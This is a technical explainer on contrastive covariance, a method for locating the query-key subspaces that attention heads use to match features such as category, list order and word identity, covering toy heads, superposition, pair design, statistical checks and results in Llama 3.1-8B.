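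The estimated rank is again the number of largest singular values needed for their squares to add up to 99% of the squared Frobenius norm, which is the sum of the squares of all the matrix's entries. A cut-off is necessary because sampling error gives every measured ΔC full rank.

The 1% that the rule leaves out can include a stronger direction when the feature has a higher rank. If a feature has one strong direction, the rule misses a second only if its singular value is less than about a tenth of the first. If the feature has eleven equally strong directions, the rule misses a twelfth whose singular value is almost a third of theirs.

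Sampling error can instead raise the estimated rank. In a head with 16 dimensions, ΔC has 256 entries. For a feature of rank 1 with singular value σ, random errors of about σ/160 in each entry add up to 1% of the total, so slightly larger errors can raise the estimated rank to 2 or more. In larger heads, the errors must be even smaller to avoid this. The estimate is therefore more reliable for strong features and large samples.

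### Tests on the trained heads

Lee and colleagues computed ΔC for both hidden variables in each trained head and compared the estimated ranks with the true ones. The method recovered both ranks as long as the head had enough dimensions for both variables. They state this condition as r₁ + r₂ < d_head in one place and as r₁ + r₂ ≤ d_head in others. With 8 dimensions and ranks from 2 to 6, the difference affects the five of 25 combinations that fall exactly on the limit. Ten others fall below it and ten above.

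The method could recover the correct rank but the wrong directions, so Lee and colleagues also checked the directions in one head with 16 dimensions, r₁ = 3 and r₂ = 5. They projected the queries and keys onto the recovered subspaces for z₁ and plotted the result with PCA. The three signs in z₁ have eight combinations, which correspond to the corners of a cube. The plot showed this cube, and queries and keys with the same z₁ fell into the same clusters. In the continuous version, the plot showed a round cloud, as expected for normally distributed values.

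The cube shows more than the derivation guarantees, which is only that the subspace contains z₁. A linear encoding could have turned the cube into a slanted box or placed the queries and keys in different positions. More importantly, if the recovered subspace had picked up much of z₂, the points at each corner would have spread out, because z₂ has 32 possible values.

To test whether the head uses these directions, Lee and colleagues changed them and observed its attention. They took the key at the correct position and the key at another position, chosen at random, and exchanged their coordinates within the recovered subspace. With P = VVᵀ, the projection onto the key directions, the two new keys are

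k̃_original = k_original + P(k_target − k_original)

k̃_target = k_target + P(k_original − k_target)

The exchange moves only the coordinates inside the subspace. If the subspace contains the features the head matches on, attention should move with those coordinates to the new position.

On 51,200 test samples, swapping the coordinates in the subspaces of both variables moved all the attention from the original position to the target. Swapping coordinates in random subspaces of the same dimension moved much less attention.

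This random baseline is strong. On average, a random subspace with half of the head's dimensions carries half of the difference between the two logits, so exchanging it makes them equal. In all the settings that Lee and colleagues list, r₁ + r₂ is at least half the head size, so their combined random exchanges changed at least half of the key's dimensions. They found that the random exchange does better as r₁ + r₂ approaches the head size, because it then swaps the two keys almost completely. When the swap is nearly complete, the comparison is no longer a useful test of the method.

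Lee and colleagues conclude from the exchange that they have found the correct subspace for each variable. The result for both variables together supports only the weaker claim that the two subspaces jointly contain everything the head uses to find its target. Exchanging all eight dimensions would have worked equally well if the method had divided them wrongly between z₁ and z₂. The cube is more direct evidence that the division is right.

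### When the head splits a feature

ΔC shows where a feature lies, but not how much it contributes to the logit. For this, Lee and colleagues use a second matrix. Substituting the hidden variables into the logit, again without labels and noise, gives

ℓ = z_qᵀ G z_k,  G = BᵀW_QᵀW_K A

Here z_q lists all the entries of z₁ and z₂ in the query, z_k lists those in the key, and A and B combine the embedding matrices of the two variables. The entry of G in row i and column j measures how strongly entry i of z_q interacts with entry j of z_k. Kamath and colleagues break down logits in Claude 3.5 Haiku in the same form, but they have to find the features first. In the toy task, A and B are known, so G can be computed directly from the weights.

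For the invented head, G has rows (6, 8) and (−4, 3). The diagonal entries are the rewards for matching, 6 for the category and 3 for the position. The 8 is a cross term that raises the logit of every item in the first half of the list when the query is for a fruit, so a query for a fruit in the second half gives a logit of 15 to a fruit in the first half and only 5 to the correct item. ΔC found the fruit directions in this head perfectly, even though the head attends to the wrong place for half of its queries. Knowing a feature's directions is therefore not enough to predict where the head will attend.

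The trained heads make little use of such cross terms. In the continuous task, when both variables fit into the head, G had a strong diagonal and little else. The head matched the first entry of the query's z₁ with the first entry of the key's, the second with the second, and so on. Lee and colleagues call this a feature split. They had treated z₁ as one feature with r₁ dimensions, which could have produced a solid block for z₁ and another for z₂.

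It makes sense for this task because the entries of z₁ are independent, and the researchers group them only in their notation. z₁ is reducible by Engels and colleagues' definition, like a location that splits into latitude and longitude.

It is less clear how literally to take the split. If the diagonal entries for z₁ are all about equal, that part of G is roughly a multiple of the identity matrix, which stays the same under any rotation of the coordinates. The head would then be matching z₁ as a whole just as much as entry by entry. For continuous variables with the same spread in every direction, there may be no fact about which coordinates the head uses. Signs are different because the possible values of z₁ are then the corners of a cube, and a rotation usually moves those corners to new places.

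A contrast on z₁ as a whole cannot isolate its individual entries either, because when the singular values are equal, the SVD returns an arbitrary set of axes within the subspace. To isolate the first entry, the researcher has to build other pairs whose keys differ only in that entry. For these pairs, the formula with r = 1 gives a ΔC of rank 1 with a factor of 2.

The method returns whatever the pairs define as a feature, whether or not the attention head uses it as a single unit. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and consider it part of a wider, unsettled debate about what a feature is. In a language model, a recovered rank of three could therefore reflect one three-dimensional feature or three separate features that always changed together in the researcher's pairs.

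### More features than dimensions

When r₁ + r₂ is larger than the head size, d_head, G cannot be a diagonal matrix with all r₁ + r₂ entries nonzero. Such a matrix would have rank r₁ + r₂, but G's rank is at most d_head because every interaction passes through the head's d_head coordinates. The head can ignore some entries of the hidden variables or let them overlap. Lee and colleagues found strong off-diagonal interactions that mix several entries of z₁ and z₂, which is superposition in query-key space.

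They suggest that the head can tolerate a lot of interference from the overlap as long as the correct key still has the largest logit, because softmax gives the largest logit most of the attention.

For example, suppose a two-dimensional head has to match three signs, and encodes them in both queries and keys along the directions (1, 0), (½, √3/2) and (−½, √3/2). Neighboring directions are 60 degrees apart. The diagonal entries of G are 1 and the off-diagonal entries are ½ or −½, so the interference between any two signs is half as strong as the signal.

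The head represents three signs in two dimensions, and six of the eight combinations of signs land on the corners of a hexagon. For a query on one of the corners, the matching key gets a logit of 4, and no other key gets more than 2. Larger weights widen this gap until softmax gives the matching key nearly all the attention. The other two combinations, (+, −, +) and (−, +, −), both land on the origin. Their queries are zero, so the head spreads its attention evenly and can't pick out the matching key.

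Now let z₁ be the first sign and z₂ the other two. The contrastive covariance for z₁ has rank 1 and points along (1, 0), and the one for z₂ has rank 2. Both results are correct, since the derivation doesn't require the two variables to occupy separate subspaces of the head. But the subspace for z₂ is the whole plane, which includes the line for z₁. Swapping the z₂ coordinates between two keys therefore swaps z₁ as well, and projecting a key onto the line for z₁ gives a number that also depends on z₂.

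So subtraction can remove z₂ from the covariance without removing it from the subspace. An analyst needs to compute ΔC for both features to see that their subspaces overlap.

Superposition also affected the rank estimates in the trained heads, which no longer matched the true ranks once r₁ + r₂ exceeded the limit. The algebra of ΔC holds at any head size, so apart from sampling error, an estimate that is too low must come from the weights. Above the limit, a head may encode some directions of z₁ so weakly that they fall within the 1% that the rule discards, or it may not encode them at all. In either case, the estimate reflects how the head encodes z₁ and is lower than the variable's true rank.

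The heads trained on signs also had an asymmetric G, so the interaction between one entry of the query and another entry of the key could differ in strength from the reverse pairing. The heads trained on continuous values did not show this asymmetry, and Lee and colleagues do not explain why.

Crowding may not affect all directions equally. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) describes a preliminary experiment with small heads whose true features were also known. One head had five dimensions, and the number of feature pairs that mattered for its attention varied from five to ten. As that number grew, the features overlapped mainly on the singular vector with the smallest singular value, while most of the others still corresponded to one feature each. The experiment analysed the head's own singular vectors, not those of ΔC, but if the same pattern holds for ΔC,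 the strongest directions that a contrast finds would be the safest to interpret.

Lee and colleagues leave open how often superposition occurs in real models, but there is some evidence of a different kind that it does. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) collects signs that language models spread a single attention feature over several heads. For example, attempts to interpret GPT-2's heads one at a time failed for more than 90% of them, and many heads contribute to some of the features in the output of attention layers. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) gives a reason why a model might be built this way. Distributing the matching over many small heads reduces interference between features, although heads that are too small fail because their rank is too low.

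A contrastive covariance describes one head at a time. If a model spreads a feature over five heads, the ΔC of any one head can be accurate and still capture only part of why the model attends where it does.

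## How should the positive and negative pairs be chosen?

In the derivation of ΔC, the other variable cancelled because both keys in a triplet had the same value of it. With a language model, a researcher can choose the text and tokens but can't directly set the features of the keys. For the other features to cancel, each must still have the same query-key covariance in the positive and negative conditions, while the match on the chosen feature must differ between them.

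The second half of the rule requires only that positive and negative pairs agree on a nuisance feature equally often. If positive pairs agree on it 80% of the time, the feature cancels as long as negative pairs also agree on it 80% of the time.

Suppose queries and keys carry two features, each with a value of +1 or −1. The chosen feature agrees in every positive pair and disagrees in every negative pair, so its average product is 1 in the positive pairs and −1 in the negative pairs, a difference of 2. The second feature agrees in 80% of the positive pairs, which gives an average product of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and in 50% of the negative pairs, which gives 0. Its difference of 0.6 also enters ΔC. In general, this unwanted contribution is twice the difference between the second feature's two rates of agreement, here 2(0.8 − 0.5).

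ΔC also scales each feature by how strongly the head encodes it. Suppose the chosen feature and the nuisance feature lie at right angles. If the head encodes both with strength 1, their singular values are 2 and 0.6, so the chosen feature gives the leading direction. If the head encodes the nuisance feature four times as strongly, its singular value rises to 2.4 and it gives the leading direction instead, even though the pairs differ perfectly in the chosen feature.

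The 99% rule returns a rank of two in both cases, which reveals the leak only to someone who already knows that the chosen feature has rank one. A leak smaller than about a tenth of the signal falls into the 1% that the rule discards. The leaking feature's rates of agreement in the positive and negative pairs can therefore differ by about 10 percentage points without being detected if it is as strong as the chosen feature, but by only 2.5 points if it is four times as strong.

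With 1,000 pairs in each condition, the leak is easy to remove by dropping 375 of the 500 negative pairs that disagree on the nuisance feature. This leaves 500 that agree and 125 that disagree, which raises agreement to the 80% needed. But this only works if the researcher has thought of the nuisance feature and can measure it.

### Three designs for attention heads

Lee and colleagues built three kinds of pairs for language models. All of them take the query from the last token of the prompt.

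| Design | Positive key | Negative key | What the two conditions share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | An item in the requested category | An item in any other category | The prompt and the query |
| Order | The box whose position matches that of the requested object | A box in another position | The prompt and the query |
| Word identity | The box of the requested object | The same box after replacing the object | Position, box letter and the other objects |

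The category design uses the earlier fruit task, with 2,000 prompts that list at least five items from each category. Lee and colleagues compute a separate ΔC for each requested category, so every query in the fruit matrix comes from a request for fruit, and these queries should be nearly identical. If they are, ΔC is approximately the average query multiplied by the difference between the average fruit key and the average key of the other items. That matrix has a rank of about one, however many dimensions the category has. Random list order keeps position from affecting the key direction, but other differences between the average fruit and the average non-fruit, such as word length, still affect it.

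The other two designs concern binding, the way a model keeps track of which things belong together. The prompts put nine objects into nine lettered boxes ("the jam is in box Z") and then ask which box holds one of the objects. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, distinguish three ways to find the answer:

- In the positional mechanism, which Lee and colleagues call order-ID, the model works out that the jam is in, say, the second pair and retrieves the second box.
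- In the lexical mechanism, it uses the word "jam" itself to find the box that goes with it. This is possible because the token for the box comes after "jam" and can take in information about it.
- In the reflexive mechanism, an earlier step has already found the answer, and the query contains a pointer straight to it.

A model could find the answer using a position, a word or a pointer, and in an ordinary prompt all three lead to the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated them with pairs of prompts. In one prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Tim. In the other, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. They copied the vector at the last token of the second prompt into the model's run on the first. A copied position (second) would give "jam", a copied word (Ann) would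 give "ale", and a copied pointer (to "pie") would give "pie". If the copied vector had no effect, the answer would remain "tea".

"Pie" is also the answer to the second prompt, so the copied vector might contain the answer itself instead of a pointer. Distinguishing these possibilities required a further experiment.

The models mixed the three mechanisms. In Gemma 2 2B, with lists of 20 groups, position determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. A model that combined all three mechanisms predicted the distribution of next tokens with 95% agreement. Because language models use both order and word identity, a contrast meant to isolate order has to keep word identity out.

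### Does fixing the requested word keep word identity out?

It isn't obvious that the order design separates order from word identity. The box in the matching position is also the box of the requested object, so both order and word identity match in every positive pair and neither matches in any negative pair. To address this, Lee and colleagues request the same object in all 3,000 prompts and shuffle the order of the nine objects.

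The formula shows what this achieves. Suppose the requested object is always jam. Write the query as a(p) + c, where p is the position of the jam and c is everything that stays the same across prompts, including the word "jam". Leaving out other features, the keys are

k⁺ = b(p) + v_jam

k⁻ = b(p′) + v_other

where p′ is another position and v stands for the word that belongs to the box. If shuffling makes all positions equally likely, multiplying out gives

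ΔC = E[a(p)(b(p) − b(p′))ᵀ] + q̄(v_jam − v̄_other)ᵀ

Here q̄ is the average query and v̄_other is the average over the other eight words. The first term is the order feature. The second is word identity, which remains but occupies only one pair of directions. These are the average query and the difference between jam and the other words. If the requested object had varied over all nine words, word identity could have occupied up to eight pairs.

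This argument comes from the formula and assumes that order and word identity contribute additively to the keys. If it is right, one dimension of an order subspace found this way may be unrelated to order. That dimension could even be a strong one, because the average query includes everything the prompts have in common.

Two remedies follow from the same formula. Subtracting the average query from every query removes the second term and leaves the first unchanged. Alternatively, since the algebra doesn't require a query and a key to come from the same prompt, the keys could come from a different one, in which the jam is somewhere else and its box is left out. The box at position p then belongs to some other word, so neither condition contains a match on word identity.

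Lee and colleagues test the order subspace on requested objects that they hadn't used to build it. A direction that separates jam from the other eight words should help little with those objects, so the test can show that the rest of the subspace carries order, but not that the jam direction is absent.

Neither fixing the object nor subtracting the average query helps against the reflexive mechanism. The answer is the box in the matching position, and its letter can change from prompt to prompt even when the object stays the same. If the query contains a pointer to that letter, the pointer matches only in the positive condition and can leak along many directions.

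The word-identity design is better controlled. Lee and colleagues copy each prompt and replace the requested object, for example jam with pen. The positive key is the token for box Z in the original, and the negative key is the same token in the copy. Position, box letter and answer are the same in both, so order and any pointer to the answer cancel. Both keys must be paired with the original query, which asks for the jam. If the copy's key were paired with the copy's query, which asks for the pen, both conditions would contain a match and most of the signal would cancel too.

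Replacing jam with pen changes the category as well as the word, from a food to a writing tool. A head that matched only on broad categories would produce a strong ΔC, which the researcher might mistake for evidence of a feature of individual words. Replacing jam with honey would be a stricter test, because both are foods.

### Matched pairs and independent sets

C⁺ and C⁻ are separate averages, so it makes no difference which positive example a researcher pairs with which negative one. But the two sets should contain the same nuisance values. Matched pairs guarantee this for everything the designer copies from one member to the other. Independently drawn sets match only on average, and only if both come from the same kind of text.

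Suppose a nuisance feature agrees in half of all pairs in both populations. With 100 independently drawn pairs in each condition, its leak has a standard deviation of √(2/100), or 0.14, compared with a signal of 2. With 3,000 pairs in each condition, the standard deviation falls to 0.026. With matched keys, the leak is exactly zero.

Real data can show a much larger gap. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports the same contrast in two ways over a set of test prompts. Comparing the conditions within each prompt gives an effect size (the difference divided by its standard deviation) of 0.502, while treating the conditions as two independent samples gives 0.0803. At these effect sizes, the unpaired comparison would need nearly 80 times as many examples per condition to distinguish the difference from noise equally well.

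When the data has no natural pairs, a researcher can try to match examples afterwards. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) compare answers to medical questions with answers to general instructions, and unsafe responses with safe ones. From each activation in the positive set, they subtract the most similar activation in a batch from the negative set. They reason that an activation contains information about both the token and its context, so subtracting a similar activation should remove the information about the token and leave the information about the context.

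This search has a drawback that they don't discuss. Similarity between whole activations includes similarity in the chosen feature, so the search favours the negative examples that look most like positive ones. It can therefore remove part of the signal along with the nuisance variation. Several positive activations can also share one negative, which gives some negative examples more weight than others.

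The covariances can partly compensate when the positive and negative examples are poorly matched. Xenos and colleagues tested this with ten concepts from a steering benchmark. They sorted the prompts into five topics and deliberately drew about 90% of the training examples from one topic. The average activation, measured from the common centre of all classes, then pointed mostly along the topic direction, with a cosine of 0.849 (1 would be the same direction and 0 a right angle). Projecting it onto their contrastive subspace, which they did without topic labels, reduced the cosine to 0.071. The skew cut the steering score by 46% without the projection and by 12% with it.

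One likely reason is that a skewed topic shifts an average without changing a mean square. A feature with values of +1 and −1 has a mean square of 1 whether 50% or 90% of the examples have the value +1. Subtracting the covariances therefore cancels the topic, provided that the other classes also vary in topic and the common centre stays near the midpoint of the two values. This cancellation isn't guaranteed for query-key covariances, because the product of a query value and a key value changes sign when the two disagree, so the pairs used for attention heads have to be chosen correctly.

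### Close and distant negatives

A negative example can be close to the positive one, like a vegetable for a fruit, or distant, like a vehicle. This choice partly defines the feature. Suppose a head encodes fruits with two signs, one for food and one for sweetness. Fruits differ from vehicles in both signs, so the key direction in ΔC mixes food and sweetness. If the negatives are vegetables instead, the food sign is the same in both conditions and cancels, which leaves a key direction for sweetness alone. The rank of ΔC can't be used to detect this difference, because it is about one in both cases when every query is for fruit.

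Negatives that closely resemble the positive example isolate the chosen feature better because fewer other features change with it. They also weaken the signal, since the contrast removes whatever the two examples share. For example, a researcher who contrasts fruits only with vegetables will find what distinguishes the two, and may wrongly conclude that the head ignores whether something is food.

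In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) automate the search for close negatives. To separate "bank" from "treasury", they ask the model to guess a word from each of two lists of clues. Both lists contain clues that fit either word, such as "money" and "finance". The list for "bank" adds "teller" and "account", and the list for "treasury" adds "bonds" and "reserve". The language model GPT-4o writes 500 pairs of lists for each pair of words, but only about 130 pass all four filters.

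The four filters are a useful list of what can go wrong with generated pairs. The first removes lists that contain the answer or a near-synonym, and pairs whose lists differ in length by more than two tokens. The second has GPT-4o check each pair again, for example for clues that don't fit both words. The third drops pairs whose two lists a linear classifier can't tell apart using the model's activations. The fourth merges near-duplicates, which would make the sample look larger than it is. The third filter seems the least reliable, because a classifier can separate two lists by an artefact as easily as by their meaning.

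The resulting vectors pushed sentence completions towards the target word where it fitted, with an average score of 1.28 out of 2, and rarely did so in unrelated sentences (0.18). But Wang and colleagues compare them with a vector built from the model's input embeddings, which differs in several other ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of close negatives. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) makes a more direct comparison by training models on false answers to science questions. Plausible wrong answers to the same question helped more than random wrong answers, but the experiment changes the model's weights instead of measuring its activations, so it is only an analogy.

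Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) make the opposite choice in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*. They take the activation at a word such as "Jupiter" and subtract the average over 100 unrelated words, from "gondola" to "knowledge". They avoid contrasting prompts so that the peculiarities of a few prompts can't affect the result. The result keeps everything that distinguishes "Jupiter" from a typical word.

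They then use the vector to construct an input instead of choosing one. They start with a grey image and adjust it until its activations in the model Gemma 3 4B point in the same direction as the word's vector. Unconstrained optimisation tends to find patterns that exploit quirks of one model, so they add random shifts and noise and count an image as a success only if a different model, GPT-5, recognises the concept. With a hint about the category, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals even when the images were optimised for the first layer.

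An optimiser could in principle also produce contrast pairs, and it would be good at making two inputs differ along a chosen direction. But the inputs might differ in that way only for the network used to optimise them. Testing the pairs on a second model that played no part in the optimisation is therefore a sensible check, although a pair might fail only because it was poorly optimised.

### Wording and token position

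Most experiments on how to construct pairs use mean differences, usually for steering. They still show what can enter a contrast unnoticed, because ΔC also includes any difference in the average query-key product between the conditions.

Many pairs differ in more than the intended feature. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts a request for a professional email about quarterly performance with a request to text a friend about how the quarter went. The pair is meant to capture formality, but the medium and audience also change. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026), pairs such as "young woman" and "old man" gave a direction for age that also changed the gender of the person in the image. The proposed fix is to balance gender across the two conditions.

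Minimal pairs differ by only one word. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) puts 100 subjects into a template to make sentences like "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". The two sentences in each pair match in topic, length and syntax. But the differing word comes last, so activations taken at the last token also encode which word it is. Taking the activation at a later token that both sentences share would reduce this problem, if the model carries the emotion forward to that token.

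Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how much the choice of token and the prompt's wording affect the vector. He built mean-difference vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, putting the same underlying questions into seven prompt formats. Some formats appended the answer and took the activation there, while others took it just before the model answered. Some added instructions or worked examples that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Across formats, vectors for the same behaviour had cosines between 0.07 (almost at right angles) and 0.86. The lowest cosines were between formats with and without an appended answer. Braun points out that choosing an answer and continuing after it require different computations.

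No format steered consistently better than the others. The seven vectors may be different approximations of one complicated feature, as Braun suggests, or they may each contain a useful part and a different artefact. The cosines can't distinguish these explanations.

Answer labels can also leak into the contrast. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) contrasts cases that a model gets right with cases that it gets wrong. If most of the errors fall on one answer, the contrast captures a preference for the other answer instead of better reasoning. Switching from mean differences to principal components didn't help. The suggested remedies are to balance right and wrong cases within each answer, swap the labels in the template, or remove the directions that directly promote the labels.

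A direction can even capture almost none of the feature it was meant to isolate. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) studies a direction built from contrasts meant to capture social bias, using questions that include "unknown" as an option. At the stronger of two settings, the direction raised the rate of "unknown" answers by 7 percentage points but changed the model's preference between the groups by less than half a point. It was also nearly orthogonal to the direction designed to change that preference, with an average cosine of −0.016. A bias score alone could have made the direction look successful, because a model that answers "unknown" more often gives fewer biased answers.

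### How many pairs are enough

A head in Llama 3.1-8B has 128 dimensions, so its ΔC has 16,384 entries. Suppose each of 3,000 prompts contributes one matrix q(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ, whose entries contain independent noise with standard deviation σ. Averaging reduces the noise variance of each entry to σ²/3,000. Across all entries, the noise adds 16,384σ²/3,000, or about 5.5σ², to the squared norm of ΔC.

For the 99% rule to return a rank of one, a lone signal has to account for at least 99% of the total. Its squared singular value must therefore be at least 99 times 5.5σ², which makes the singular value at least about 23σ. Spread over 16,384 entries, that is only about 0.18σ in a typical entry, so the signal can be much weaker than the noise in any single prompt.

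Below this threshold, the rule counts far too many feature dimensions. For example, a one-dimensional signal of 10σ is easy to see in the singular values, because the largest one that noise produces on its own is about 0.4σ. But the noise still makes up about 5% of the squared norm, so the rule adds about 50 noise directions to reach 99%.

In real activations, the noise isn't independent from entry to entry. Queries and keys vary mostly along a few directions, and the noise is concentrated in those directions too. This noise can look like a low-rank feature, so a low estimated rank doesn't prove that ΔC contains a signal.

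Mean differences need less data. In Braun's experiments, vectors from 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from all 500 pairs for most behaviours, though the 150 were part of the 500, which raises the cosine slightly. With instructions in the prompt and no appended answer, ten pairs were usually enough. But the instructions themselves differ between the conditions in much the same way in every pair, and a constant artefact also makes a vector converge quickly. Fast convergence alone is therefore not a good reason to use instructions.

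More prompts don't help if they repeat the same content. In the order design, the requested object is the same in all 3,000 prompts, so the peculiarities of that word never average out.

### Checks on a finished contrast

To measure the noise, a researcher can shuffle the conditions by tossing a coin for each triplet to decide which key counts as positive, then computing ΔC again. The signal then averages to about zero, while the noise keeps its size and main directions. Repeating this about a hundred times shows how large the singular values get by chance. Only directions in the real ΔC whose singular values exceed this range should count towards the rank. In the order design, the researcher instead picks a random box in each prompt as the matching one.

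Shuffling doesn't detect leaks. A leak is a real difference between the conditions, so random shuffling removes it along with the signal. The real ΔC therefore stands out from the shuffled versions whether it comes from the signal or from a leak.

Splitting the data gives a second estimate of the noise. The researcher takes the leading directions u and v from one half of the prompts and computes uᵀΔCv using ΔC from the other half. The result is close to the first half's singular value if the difference is real, and close to zero if the directions only fit noise. Like shuffling, a random split cannot detect a leak, because both halves contain it.

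It is better to split the pairs by content. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), which studies negation, divides 350 sentence pairs per language into sets of 150, 100 and 100 that share no predicates. A direction that depends on particular predicates would fail on the later sets. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors* uses 50 held-out prompts, some of which change the topic or the genre.

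Removing outlying pairs is less reliable. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) found that a few outlying instruction pairs diluted the direction for a concept in the small Gemma 2 2B, and that removing them improved steering in 67% of matched comparisons. For the same concept in the larger Gemma 3 27B, removing the outliers made steering worse. Outlying pairs may be mistakes, or they may be the only ones without an artefact that the others share.

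The most direct test for a leak uses held-out pairs that agree on one feature and disagree on the other. In the example with 80% agreement, the researcher would build four groups of pairs, one for each combination of agreeing or disagreeing on the chosen feature and on the nuisance feature, and compute the average of (uᵀq)(vᵀk) in each. If u and v carry the chosen feature, this average changes sign with the chosen feature and stays the same when only the nuisance feature changes. If they carry the nuisance feature instead, the reverse happens. For order and word identity, the test needs mismatched prompts like the ones about Ann and Tim.

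## What has the method found in language models?

Lee and colleagues applied contrastive covariance to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and repeated the main interventions on a smaller model, Qwen 3-4B Instruct. They present the Qwen results only as graphs, so the ranks and clusters described here come from Llama.

### Categories

The three heads selected were those that gave the requested items the most attention relative to all other items on the 2,000 category prompts. The contrastive covariances for fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries all had rank one, as expected when the query is nearly constant. The result still suggests that there was little noise, because the 99% rule would otherwise have counted extra directions.

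Lee and colleagues projected queries and keys onto the subspace spanned by the five directions and plotted them with PCA. The first component separated queries from keys. On the second and third, each category formed its own cluster, and the queries for a category lined up with the keys of its items. Part of this alignment may come from the method, since the SVD pairs query and key directions that vary together when the category matches.

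A second plot, which shows only keys but covers 13 categories, is more informative. Countries, states and cities lie near each other, as do male and female names, animals and birds, and the various kinds of food and drink. The contrast for countries counts cities and fruits equally as negatives, so the grouping of countries with cities comes from the model rather than from the pairs.

### Order and word identity

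Lee and colleagues kept the heads that attended to the correct box in at least 30% of the 3,000 binding prompts. Guessing among the nine boxes would be right 11% of the time. Nine of Llama's 1,024 heads met the threshold, which is fairly low, since a head can meet it and still attend to the wrong place in most prompts.

The ΔC for order usually had rank 2 or 3, and the ΔC for word identity usually had rank 9 or 10. The rank for word identity might simply reflect the use of nine objects per prompt, because the number of different words in the data limits the rank of a contrast on words. Lee and colleagues therefore varied the number of objects. The ranks differed between heads but levelled off once there were enough objects, so the number of objects doesn't seem to explain them.

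The order feature has a rank of only two or three, but it could have a rank of up to eight if each of the nine positions had its own independent direction. The low rank suggests that the positions lie along a curve, much like the character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, though one of the dimensions may instead carry the identity of the requested object.

The projected queries and keys again formed clusters, by position in one subspace and by word in the other. Lee and colleagues also ran ordinary PCA on the raw queries and keys, without contrasting pairs, and the first few components showed order. But PCA didn't show how many dimensions the order feature has, or where to look for word identity.

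### How much attention a swap moves

Lee and colleagues tested these subspaces by exchanging key coordinates, as they had in the small trained heads. They used 1,000 test samples for each task and random subspaces as the baseline.

In the category task, Lee and colleagues swapped coordinates between a requested item and a random item from another category. This moved attention from, say, a fruit to an animal, much more effectively than swapping five random dimensions. It did not move all the attention, which the researchers take as a sign that the heads also use features the method had not isolated.

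In the binding task, swapping either the order coordinates or the word-identity coordinates moved some of the attention to the other box. Swapping both moved most of it, while swapping coordinates in random subspaces had a negligible effect. The order subspace also worked when the requested objects were new, so it can't encode only object identity.

They give these effects in words and graphs, without percentages. To see what "most of the attention" implies, let D be the difference between the two boxes' logits after division by √d_head, and let s be the share of D that comes from the exchanged coordinates. The exchange removes this share from one box and gives it to the other, so the new difference is

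D(1 − 2s)

Suppose D is 4, order accounts for 30% of it and word identity for 45%, and the two subspaces don't overlap. These numbers are invented, and the last column leaves out the other seven boxes.

| Coordinates exchanged | Share of D | New difference | Attention on the other box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4 | 2% |
| 13 random dimensions | 10% | 3.2 | 4% |
| Order | 30% | 1.6 | 17% |
| Word identity | 45% | 0.4 | 40% |
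| Both | 75% | −2 | 88% |

Exchanging both sets of coordinates moves most of the attention, even though a quarter of the logit difference lies outside them. Softmax exaggerates any lead in the logits, so a subspace that accounts for somewhat more than half of the difference can seem to account for nearly all of it. The effects on attention are also not additive, although the shares of the logit difference are, so a large joint effect is not evidence that the head combines order and word identity in some special way.

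The random baseline is much weaker here than in the small heads, where it often replaced at least half of the key. In Llama, 13 random dimensions out of 128 account for only about 10% of the logit difference on average, so replacing them could hardly have moved much attention. Beating this baseline shows that the subspaces are better than arbitrary ones, but not that finding them required a contrast. The first three principal components of the keys would have been a harder baseline to beat, especially for order.

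### Dividing a logit between features

An exchange shows that a subspace matters, but not how much it contributes to a given logit. For that, Lee and colleagues split the query into three parts. With P = UUᵀ as the projection onto a feature's query directions, they compute

q_order = P_order q

q_word = P_word (q − q_order)

q_rest = q − q_order − q_word

The three parts add up to q. Since the logit is linear in the query, multiplying each part by the same key gives three contributions that add up to the logit.

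The result depends on which feature is projected out first, unless the two subspaces are at right angles. Suppose order lies along (1, 0, 0) and word identity along (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the query is (5, 5, 2) and the key is (2, 1, 1). Without dividing by √d_head, the logit is 10 + 5 + 2 = 17.

If we separate out order first, q_order is (5, 0, 0), which contributes 10. This leaves (0, 5, 2), whose projection onto the word direction is (2.4, 3.2, 0), which contributes 8. The rest of the query, (−2.4, 1.8, 2), contributes −1. Starting with word identity instead gives a very different division.

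| Projected out first | Order | Word identity | Rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 10 | 8 | −1 | 17 |
| Word identity | 1.6 | 14 | 1.4 | 17 |

Lee and colleagues warn that the overlap counts towards whichever feature comes first. They start with order because its subspace has fewer dimensions. The example shows a further problem, since the unexplained part changes too. The word direction is partly an order direction, so the second projection puts back 2.4 units along the order axis, which are then offset by the rest of the query.

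Projecting the query once onto the plane that contains both directions avoids this, because there is no order to choose. It gives 15 for the two features together and 2 for the rest. How to divide the 15 between the features remains ambiguous, because some of it belongs to both.

Lee and colleagues show how one head's attention logits on one prompt divide into an order part and a word-identity part. Word identity contributes more, although they point out that its subspace is also larger. A visible part of the logits remains unexplained. The two parts also wrongly favour different boxes, which the final attention weights might hide.

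A large unexplained contribution in such a chart affects attention only if it differs between boxes, because adding the same amount at every position doesn't change the softmax. The method also splits only the query and takes the dot product of its order part with the whole key, so the order contribution can include interactions with key features unrelated to order.

### Could the swap use a pathway that the model doesn't?

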